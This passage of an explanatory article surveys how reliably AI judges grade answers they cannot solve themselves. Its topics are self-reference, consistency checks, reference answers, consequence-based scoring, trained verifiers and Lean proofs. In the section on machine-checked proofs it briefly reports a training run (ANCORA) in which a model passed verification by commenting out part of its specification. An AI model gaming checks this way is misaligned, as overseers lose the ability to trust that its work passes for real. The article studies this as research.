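Some of GPT-4o's drop may come from pairs in which one answer was the reference itself, the judge's own wrong response. By the earlier estimate, these make up about a quarter of the pairs on unsolved questions. A fall of 28 percentage points in accuracy on those pairs alone would account for the whole drop. Self-reference might therefore do less harm when the judge grades only other models' answers.

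Single grading shows no consistent harm on questions the judge could not solve. Llama and Qwen improved, and did so again with a reworded prompt, possibly because they had been too lenient and having any reference made them reject more wrong answers.

Krumdick and colleagues also tested wrong references by having people edit the expert answers to make the final answer wrong while keeping the style. On the questions GPT-4o had solved, the five judges' pooled kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with the wrong one. Using an expert answer to an unrelated question as the reference did not lower kappa, which was 0.50.

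The wrong reference lowered kappa only on questions the judge had solved itself, from 0.56 to 0.22. On the others, kappa barely changed, from 0.22 to 0.24. The judges lost the advantage they normally had on questions they could answer, mostly because the wrong reference made them reject correct responses.

The prompt told the judges that the reference was always correct, so a judge that followed it strictly would have rejected every correct response. When judges accepted one anyway, it was usually because they mistakenly claimed it agreed with the reference. GPT-4o was the only one of the five that sometimes noticed the error in the reference. In one case, it pointed out that the reference had swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, and it accepted the correct response.

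A judge is probably less likely to catch an error in its own solution, because it has already made that mistake. A program that compares final answers cannot catch such an error.

### The solving accuracy at which solving first helps

On MMLU Pro, Lin and colleagues found that self-reference gave a higher F1 than their ordinary solve-first prompt only for judges that solved more than about 50% of the questions. They warn that the threshold will vary between datasets.

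The matching formula suggests what moves it. If ordinary grading has a balanced accuracy of B, matching does better when

p > (2B − 1 + q) / (1 + q)

Suppose ordinary grading is 65% accurate. If wrong answers match 10% of the time, the judge has to solve more than 36% of the problems for matching to do better. If they match 42% of the time, the average that Kim and colleagues found on mostly ten-option questions, it has to solve more than 51%. The threshold is higher for a judge that already grades well without its own solution. With ordinary grading at 75% and the same 42% match rate, the judge has to solve more than 65%.

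The 51% is close to what Lin and colleagues observed, but the agreement is partly luck. The 65% is an assumption, their judges could overrule the reference, and they measured F1 instead of balanced accuracy. The threshold also applies to a judge's average, so a judge well above it can still do worse on the questions it fails.

Chenyu Zhou (July 2026) found a similar reversal with programming tasks. In the test described earlier, the gap between Qwen3 8B's acceptance rate and the pass rate on hidden tests narrowed when the judge committed to its own solution first. For Qwen3 1.7B, whose solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 percentage points. The smaller model had also written the candidate programs, so its own solutions probably shared some of their mistakes. Zhou concludes that committing first helped every larger judge, but gives figures with and without commitment only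 for the 8B model.

### Programs that shared the judge's bug

Gozel shows what can happen when someone repeatedly selects answers using a judge's scores. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks, eight at a time for 12 rounds, or 96 programs per run. Half of each program's score came from tests used in the search and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The two highest-scoring programs became the starting point for the next batch. Gozel also ran hidden tests that did not affect the search, and counted a program as wrongly approved if it scored at least 0.8 but failed them.

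On two of the tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the first round, so the judge had no incorrect programs to approve. The table shows how many incorrect programs the judge approved on the other two tasks, with two runs per condition.

| Task | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

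The first task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The wrong programs also merged intervals that do neither, such as 1–2 and 3–4, and no test in the search covered that case. With commit-first judging, Opus wrote its own program once, before scoring, and compared every candidate with it. Gozel did not record that program in the earliest runs, but the recorded one passed all three hidden checks.

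On the second task, the judge's own program accepted malformed durations. A candidate that correctly rejected them could lose points for differing from the judge's program, so the search could favour programs with the same bug.

The final results were also worse with commit-first judging. Both runs with ordinary judging ended with fully correct programs. With commit-first judging, one run ended at 96% on the hidden tests and the other at 67%, even though that run's evaluation score was a nearly perfect 0.99.

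The judge's own program also scored 67%, and Gozel suggests that the search had settled on the judge's mistake. This is plausible, but the matching scores are weak evidence for it, because there were only three hidden checks and any program that failed exactly one would score 67%.

The experiment ran each of four tasks twice, and two of the tasks were uninformative. This is enough to show that commit-first judging can backfire, but not how often. All 96 verdicts in a run depended on a single solution by the judge, so its success on the interval task may have been partly luck. When Gozel tested Opus separately, it solved that task in one of three attempts. If its true success rate were one in three, both runs would start from a correct program about one time in nine.

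### Testing the judge as a solver

That separate test is the simplest way to check in advance whether a judge's solutions are good enough. It correctly flagged the duration task as unsafe for commit-first judging, because neither Opus nor the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in any of three attempts. On the interval task, which Haiku had solved every time, Haiku wrongly approved only 4 of 96 programs in a single run with ordinary judging.

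However, it would be hard to decide beforehand how to interpret one success in three attempts, and four tasks are too few to establish a cutoff. A judge that solves a task 70% of the time has a 34% chance of solving it three times in a row, and one that solves it 60% of the time has a 6% chance of failing three times in a row. Ten successes in ten attempts would be much stronger evidence, because a judge with a success rate below 74% would achieve this less than 5% of the time.

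When new problems have no answer key, the closest substitute is a sample of similar problems with known answers. The sample should match the new problems as closely as possible, because the performance of Gozel's judges varied sharply between small tasks in the same programming language. Even a close match only gives the judge's success rate on that type of problem and can't identify which of the new problems it will fail.

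### Agreement among repeated solutions

A judge can also solve the same new problem several times in separate conversations. If its answers differ, at least one is wrong, and none is a safe standard for grading. If they agree, they may be right, or the judge may be making the same mistake every time.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) measured how often each of these happens. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 800 finance questions and altered versions of them, such as ones with the question paraphrased or the options reordered. The paper scored each set of answers for consistency from 0 to 1 and treated 0.8 or more as high.

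| | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistency was a useful warning of error, since setting aside the least consistent tenth of the cases would remove 40% of the errors and lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. The other 60% of the errors were in the high-consistency group, and in 78% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Raising the consistency threshold from 0.8 to perfect consistency would hardly help, because the share of all cases that were consistent but wrong would only fall from 5.24% to 5.05%.

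High agreement among repeated answers is much weaker evidence of correctness on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question in each run. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), two small models answered each GPQA Diamond question 64 times.

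The table shows how often the most common answer was wrong despite high agreement among a model's answers. High agreement means at least 80% for Ding's models and the group of questions with the highest agreement for Bahuguna's.

| Model | Study | Share wrong despite high agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ding | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | Ding | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Ding | 36% |
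| Qwen2.5 7B | Bahuguna | 47.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Ding | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | Bahuguna | 71.4% |

The Claude figures are rough because they come from only 48 questions with ten answers each. GPT-4.1 had no instruction to reason step by step, so it might do better as a judge if it wrote out its solutions. Ding also notes that some GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which would make agreement look less reliable than it is.

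These results don't contradict the 5.8% for finance questions. In the finance study, consistency was high for 93% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. If those rates held on a set of problems where the model was right only 30% of the time, about 60% of its highly consistent answers would be wrong. Consistency is therefore less reassuring on hard problems, which is where a judge's users most need reassurance.

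A judge that solves a problem several times and uses its most common answer as the reference can still end up with a wrong reference. For Qwen2.5 7B, taking the majority of 64 answers raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. Voting makes the judge almost always right when its most common answer is correct, but when that answer is wrong, voting discards the occasional correct attempt, and the judge then compares every candidate with a wrong reference.

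On multiple-choice questions, the options should be shuffled between attempts. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Some of the agreement between attempts had come from a bias toward particular positions.

### Mistakes that repetition does not expose

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats on every attempt. It found that larger models make these errors at least as often as smaller ones, and that four common error-detection methods all struggle to catch them. One of these methods measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. In the results Althoubi cites from the paper, this method scored 0.88 on errors that varied between attempts and 0.46 on errors that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

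A second model can catch some of these errors, but models often share them. In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and one of three Claude models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50–71% of the time, though this is based on only 12 to 15 questions per pair. A problem needs another look when two judges disagree about the solution, but they may both be wrong even when they agree.

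Asking the judge how confident it is does not seem to predict whether its answer is correct any better than having it solve the problem repeatedly and checking whether the answers agree. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that agreement among GPT-4.1 mini's answers had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for its stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it gave to its answer being true. The sample is too small to rank the three measures. On AIME, the model gave a usable confidence rating for only 3 of 50 problems.

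A model's internal probabilities can also mislead. In Bahuguna's test, even when Qwen2.5 7B's answer differed from its own majority answer, it typically gave the chosen option a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than the next best. Althoubi found that a high probability for Qwen3 8B's final answer was a sign of correctness with reasoning off and a sign of error with reasoning on. A confidence threshold that works in one setting may therefore fail in another, even if the only change is switching on reasoning.

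Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend checking a small labelled sample before relying on consistency in a new field. The most useful figure is the error rate among solutions on which the judge agrees with itself, because those are the ones users would trust. If 60 such solutions, each to a different problem, contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%. The sample has to be as hard as the problems the judge will face, since a judge can pass this test on easy problems and still be consistently wrong on hard ones.

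## Grading when the judge cannot solve the problem

A judge that gets the circle problem wrong can still reject 8 and accept 56 if another source shows which answer is right. An expert can supply the answer, a program can count the arrangements, or a solver can apply the candidate's method to a similar problem whose answer is known. Two other approaches rely on the judge's ability to check or recognise an answer it could not have produced.

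### A correct reference answer

Giving the judge a correct answer to compare against is the best-tested remedy. The table shows how this changed the judge's agreement (Cohen's kappa) with the experts in the finance and reasoning study by Krumdick and colleagues, counting only questions the judge had failed.

| Judge | Pairwise, no reference | Pairwise, expert reference | Single, no reference | Single, expert reference |
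|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

If there were no ties, GPT-4o's rise from 0.30 to 0.83 would mean it chose the right answer in more than 90% of pairs, up from 65%. The gains are just as large in single grading, where the judges had been close to chance.

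A small judge given a reference answer can also beat a larger judge without one. Qwen 2.5 7B with an expert's answer matched GPT-4o without one on the questions each judge had solved itself (0.78 in pairwise grading) and scored much higher on the questions each had failed (0.63 against 0.30).

These figures may slightly overstate the judges' accuracy. The experts who graded the responses saw the same reference answers as the judges. If a reference left out a valid alternative, an expert and a judge could both wrongly reject a response that used it, and the study would count that as agreement.

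A model can write the reference. Krumdick and colleagues also used GPT-4o answers that experts had marked as correct. On questions the judge had failed, the pooled kappa was 0.52 with these answers, 0.57 with expert-written ones and 0.22 with none. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error. But this comparison covers only questions that GPT-4o had solved. GPT-4o failed 61 of the 200, and for those someone would have to write the answer or find a stronger model.

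The finance set took roughly 160 hours of expert time, or about an hour per question. That includes writing the questions, so answering an existing one should take less time. Checking a model's answer should take even less, though the checker has to know the subject. The same reference can be used to grade every answer to a question, which makes references practical for a benchmark that will grade hundreds of models. Writing one is pointless for a question that comes up once, since the expert could grade the response directly.

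A reference leaves the judge almost no work when the answer is short and factual. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge that had the correct answer agreed with human graders on 98.0% of questions with one right answer and 99.3% of those with several. Proofs are much harder to compare with a reference. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tells the judge in one grading prompt that the reference is not necessarily the only valid solution and that a proof need not follow the same order or technique. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference proof and grading guidelines for each olympiad problem, but takes its main results from human experts.

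### Checking part of an answer

Without a reference answer, the judge may still be able to test something narrower than the whole answer. The simplest test is to put the answer back into the problem. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) uses logical formulas, each a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false. A program can check a proposed solution by testing each condition once. To check a claim that no solution exists, it has to try every combination of values, which means 1,024 combinations for ten variables, the most the paper uses for this check, and about a trillion for forty.

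Substitution also can't detect missing solutions. The answer x = 2 satisfies x² − 5x + 6 = 0, but if the question asked for all solutions, the answer is incomplete without x = 3. The judge also has to substitute into the original problem, because a candidate that translated a word problem into the wrong equation may give an answer that satisfies that equation but is still wrong.

A judge can't check the circle problem by substitution, but a program can go through all 5,040 arrangements of the seven numbers and count the 56 that qualify. This does solve the problem, but it takes no insight, so a judge that fails with pen-and-paper reasoning may still manage it. However, a program that fixes the position of the 7 to save time and never multiplies by seven will repeat the candidate's mistake and return 8. Checking every arrangement also becomes impractical as problems grow, since 20 numbers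 have more than two quintillion arrangements.

For software, the equivalent is to run tests. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) relies on the fact that reproducing a described bug is easier than fixing it. A model reads the bug report and writes short tests of the correct behaviour. The system keeps only the tests that fail on the original program, since failing shows that they detect something, and a proposed fix must pass them. An extra test can only make the check stricter, so the paper argues that it is safe to use tests from several models, but a faulty fix still gets through if no test covers its fault. When no model produces a usable test, the only evidence left is that the program's older tests still pass, and they would also pass after a fix that does nothing.

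A single counterexample refutes a general claim. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) defines a counterexample as an input that meets all of the claim's conditions but makes its conclusion false. One wrong solution in a study discussed below claims that every tree on n numbered points comes from a tree on n − 1 points by adding the last point in one of two ways, both of which leave that point with one or two connections. Joining point 4 to points 1, 2 and 3 makes a tree in which point 4 has three connections, so the claim is false, and the judge can see this without being able to solve the original problem. Failing to find a counterexample is much weaker evidence. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39 but not for n = 40.

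Checking individual steps raises the opposite problem, because a solution can fail a check even when its final answer is right. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) runs automatic checks of arithmetic, logical flow and constraints on solutions to school mathematics problems. About 34% of the solutions with a correct final answer failed at least one check. Some of these solutions presumably reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and the checks may have flagged others by mistake. Either way, a judge that rejected every answer whose solution failed a check would reject about a third of the correct ones.

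### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A proof written in Lean, the proof-checking language, gets the strictest check, but acceptance and rejection differ greatly in strength as evidence. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each proof in both ordinary prose and Lean, with a Lean step for every prose step. The models never saw whether the Lean version compiled. A second model call then repaired simple syntax errors and checked that the two versions matched.

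Claude Opus 5 read a sample of the prose proofs without knowing which had passed in Lean. It disputed 1 of the 52 that had passed and found no error in 20 of the 47 that had failed. Opus may have missed some real errors, but many of the failures came from the formal version alone, for example when a proof relied on an automated tool that could not finish a step. A prose proof may therefore be sound even if its formal version fails.

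When a proof checker accepts a proof, that shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the question. *ANCORA* (2026) describes training runs in which a model that wrote programs with machine-checked guarantees learned to pass by commenting out part of the specification it was supposed to satisfy. The researchers fixed this by restoring the full specification before every check. *JURY-RL* (2026), which uses Lean to score answers during training, traces most of its verification errors to the steps before Lean's check rather than to Lean's verdicts.

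None of these checks covers everything, so a judge shouldn't force their results into "correct" or "incorrect". The rule-based checker in *CoEvo* (2026) marks each reasoning step as a pass or a violation, or abstains when its rules don't cover the step. It also records whether it abstained because the question was underspecified or because no rule applied. A judge that reports partial checks this way will not mark an answer correct just because it found no errors.

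### Testing an answer by its consequences

Research problems often allow none of these checks. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposed grading a solution by how much it helps with related problems. A correct solution should contain a method that works on close variants, so it should help more than a wrong one.

In the circle problem, a solver can test the candidate solutions without the judge having to decide whether 8 or 56 is right. The solver sees the original problem with one candidate solution, and then has to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 6 in a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 15. The correct answer is 24. If the solver imitates the solution that arrived at 8, it will fix the 6 in one position, forget to multiply by the six possible positions, and answer 4. It is more likely to answer 24 after seeing the solution that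 arrived at 56.

The solver attempts each of K related problems T times, and the candidate solution C gets the score

U(C) = (number of correct attempts) / (K × T)

The related problems need known answers and suitable difficulty. If they are too easy, the solver gets them right no matter what it has read, and if they are too hard, it fails regardless.

To test the method, mathematics faculty wrote 70 research-level problems and 122 variants, with solutions. Of the 70 problems, 38 could not be solved by any of the tested models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each original problem came with nine model-written solutions, four correct and five wrong. People checked both the final answers and the derivations. Four open models then scored the solutions by ordinary judging on a scale from 1 to 10 and by consequences, with 64 runs for each method.

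Each cell below gives two percentages, the first for ordinary judging and the second for consequences. The second column is the chance that a correct solution scores higher than a wrong one, which would be 50% for random scores. The third is how often the expert's own solution scored above the average wrong one.

| Model | Top-ranked solution is correct | Correct beats wrong | Expert solution beats average wrong one |
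|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.2 / 76.3 | 71.4 / 79.6 | 48.6 / 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72.1 / 74.6 | 69.0 / 79.2 | 52.9 / 74.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 62.6 / 73.4 | 69.5 / 71.4 | 67.1 / 81.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 61.3 / 75.8 | 65.8 / 76.2 | 47.1 / 85.7 |

A random choice among the nine solutions would be correct 44% of the time. With 70 problems, the margin of error on any single figure in the first column is about 10 points, but all four models improved on all three measures. On another measure, Qwen3 235B did better when it judged in the ordinary way, placing more of the correct solutions in its top five.

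The last column has the largest gains. Experts often wrote terse solutions, and three of the four judges ranked these above the average wrong solution only about half the time. A polished summary can also satisfy a judge without helping a solver. Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS 120B had scored above average as a judge but below average by consequences. Of these, 71% skipped steps a reader would need, and 31% relied on a named result without deriving it or stating its conditions.

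Specialised reward models, which are trained to output a score instead of a written verdict, did worse than the best judges. They scored the correct solution above the wrong one between 21% and 68% of the time, depending on the model. The two lowest figures each come from a single run.

The study also looked at problems that the solver got right in almost none of 64 attempts, which is close to the strictest meaning of "cannot solve". Ordinary judges still gave correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones on average, but the gap shrank sharply as problems got harder. The gap in consequence scores shrank much less.

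The order of the two methods reversed on easier problems. On contest mathematics, GPT-OSS 20B put a correct solution first 93.5% of the time as an ordinary judge and 85.6% of the time when it judged solutions by their consequences, probably because it could solve many of the variants without help.

The method could give a high score to a solution that takes the right approach but has an error in the last line, because that solution might still teach the solver well. A correct answer with no working would score poorly because it would teach the solver nothing. The scores also only rank the candidates, so one of the nine solutions comes first even if all are wrong, and there is no natural cutoff for rejecting them all.

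Finding variants is the main cost. The faculty authors received about $600 per package of a problem, its variants and the solutions. Son and colleagues tried two cheaper sources: related theorems from earlier papers, and variants written by Gemini 3 Pro, keeping only those on which three strong models agreed on the answer. With these variants, GPT-OSS 20B's top-ranked solution was correct 72–79% of the time, compared with 43–45% for ordinary judging. However, an AI judge supplied the labels for this test, and three models can agree on a wrong answer, so the result is better evidence that automatic variants are feasible than of how well they work.

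### Training a model to judge

Early evidence that training can make a weak model a useful judge came from JudgeBench, the set of pairs in which GPT-4o wrote both answers. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9% as a prompted judge, while a reward model built on it scored 62.3%. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports training this reward model on only 80,000 pairs of better and worse responses.

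The 21-point gap overstates the effect of training, because JudgeBench's rule about swapped answers could lower only the prompted judge's score. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect its scores. Comparing reward models with each other avoids this problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 80.0% and 83.4% for two later ones built on the same Llama model, so better training raised accuracy by about 20 points with no increase in size.

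A judge may improve because it learns to solve more problems or because it learns to judge. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3 4B on different tasks for the same number of training steps. One copy practised solving mathematics problems, and its accuracy on them rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. Another practised finding errors in the Lean-labelled proofs. The table shows how well each copy judged proofs after training. The first row gives the share of proofs in which the model labelled every step correctly, and the other two give balanced accuracy.

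| Test | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out proofs from the same source | 48.2% | 48.3% | 74.7% |
| Hard2Verify, difficult proofs | 37.1% | 33.6% | 72.8% |
| Olympiad proofs graded by people | 53.8% | 52.4% | 66.4% |

Practice at solving problems did not improve judging here. This seems to conflict with the generative verifiers described earlier, which judged better after training on correct solutions. Those models were also trained on verification at the same time, so training on solutions may help only when the model is also learning to judge.

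The trained verifier was still of limited practical use. On the olympiad proofs, large commercial models reached 81–85% without special training. When the small verifier chose one of 16 attempted proofs, its choice was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on problems with final answers. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge its own answers raised its accuracy at judging another model's answers from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training it to solve problems left that accuracy at 46.0%. The model trained to judge solved only about a fifth of the problems on six benchmarks, although guessing helps far more in judging than in solving. In a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, training to solve improved judging almost as much as training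 to judge did.

The training left out every question on which all of the model's own answers were wrong, because such questions seemed beyond its ability. So the experiment provides little evidence about problems the judge never solves.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, included problems the judge cannot solve itself. Qwen3 8B often can't find the flaw in a solution unaided, but it can when it also sees a correct reference solution. They therefore trained the model to imitate, without seeing the reference, the feedback it gave when it had one. The trained verifier needs no references for new problems, although training it required them.

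The verifier then worked with an ordinary copy of the model. The copy wrote a solution, and the verifier either accepted it or explained what was wrong. After a rejection, the copy tried again, for up to 20 rounds. On science problems that Qwen3 8B had failed on every initial attempt, the final answer was right 21.0% of the time, compared with 2.1% when an untrained verifier gave the feedback. On mathematics problems that it had failed on all 32 attempts, the final answer was right only 5.5% of the time with the trained verifier.

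These results reflect the quality of both the verdicts and the advice. To assess the verdicts alone, Wu and Raghunathan compared verifiers that accepted the same share of solutions. Across the hard mathematics problems, the solutions that the trained verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct. But so few solutions were correct overall that an accepted solution could still be more likely wrong than right.

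Trained verifiers need labelled examples, and labelling proofs takes a lot of work. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to produce the labels. *ProofVerifier* (2026) instead combines agreement among several models with human audits, which reduced the annotation work by a factor of more than 12.

Requiring a verifier to accept a proof several times can make grading stricter. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if a trained verifier accepts it in all eight passes, and reports a higher F1 for this pipeline than for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. If the passes were independent and each accepted 50% of flawed proofs and 95% of correct ones, about 0.4% of the flawed proofs and 66% of the correct ones would pass all eight.

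Real passes are not independent, however. In *Beyond Consensus*, 14 models checked the same outputs. They unanimously accepted 58% of the valid outputs and 26% of the invalid ones, so requiring unanimity would give a balanced accuracy of 66%.

### Recognising facts the judge cannot recall

Judging a factual claim is different, because there may be nothing to work out. A model can recognise a fact that it fails to produce. Davidson and colleagues showed how this arises by teaching eight models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. Throughout training, they asked each model to state the facts, confirm correct versions and reject false ones. Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could state them. For a while, a model could tell true statements from false ones well above chance but could state almost none of the facts.

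Later training on unrelated facts damaged recall much more than recognition. But when the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models began stating the new answer while still accepting the old one.

The same gap appears in commercial models for real facts with moderate coverage in their training data. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 84%.

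Part of that 84% comes from games whose scores it could recall. Suppose it can always recall the scores of half the games and judges every claim about them correctly. For the other half, it must then accept 60% of the correct scores and reject 76% of the wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 68%. If it made mistakes on the games it could recall, its accuracy on the others must be even higher. So GPT-5.4 was clearly better than chance on facts it couldn't produce, unlike several of the judges in earlier sections.

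Models are worse at recognising a wrong answer when it is plausible. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a certain place in the US singles chart in a certain week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. Some facts, such as old lottery numbers, are too obscure for models even to recognise.

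More reasoning did not improve recognition overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept statements when judging, whether true or false. The study covers only facts that take a single step to look up, so the gap may not carry over to claims that combine several facts, which also involve reasoning.

### Choosing a method for three kinds of answer

For a numerical answer, the first thing to try is a direct check, either by substitution or with a program that goes through every case. In the circle problem, that means checking all 5,040 arrangements. It helps to run the program first on a case small enough to do by hand. With the numbers 1 to 3 and no limit on the products, there are six arrangements, so a program that returns 2 has wrongly counted rotations as the same arrangement. If two programs written in separate conversations give different answers, at least one of them is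 wrong.

When no direct check is possible, a reference answer is enough in most cases. If there are several worked solutions and some solved variants of the problem, the judge can use the consequence test to rank the solutions. The judge's own solution is a reasonable standard only if the judge has done well on a sample of similar problems with known answers. If it has not, or if its repeated solutions disagree, it should withhold a verdict.

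Lean should check a long proof if a formal version exists, and a person should then confirm that the formal statement matches the question. For a proof in prose, a judge can look for the first step that doesn't follow, preferably in several separate passes and with a known proof for comparison. The evaluator instructions in *OpenProblemBench* (2026) are a useful model. Evaluators must assess the argument as written, without filling in missing steps, and mark each problem as solved, partly solved or unsolved.

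One can test such a judge by taking proofs known to be correct, removing a necessary case or reversing an inequality, and counting how many damaged versions it accepts. If it accepts many, its approval of new proofs means little, though it may still be worth using to reject bad ones. *UQ* (2025), which collects questions that nobody has answered, uses model checks mainly to rule out false answers before people review the rest. The judge should withhold a verdict when its passes disagree or a key step cites a result it can't confirm. An important proof still needs an expert's review even if no pass finds an error.

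For a factual claim, the best first step is to find a reliable source and give it to the judge as the reference. Without one, the judge can grade the claim and several plausible alternatives, each in a separate conversation. If two people disagree about a basketball score from 2013 and one of them is right, a judge with GPT-5.4's acceptance rates would accept only the correct score 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, assuming its verdicts are independent. In the remaining 27% of cases, it would accept both or neither and should leave the dispute undecided. When it does decide, it would be right about 97% of the time.

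That figure applies only when one of the two people is right. When both are wrong, the judge still accepts exactly one of the scores 21% of the time. A model that refuses to state a fact also won't necessarily refuse to judge claims about it. The smallest GPT-5.4 model refused most requests to state the more obscure facts, but would still say whether other people's versions were true.
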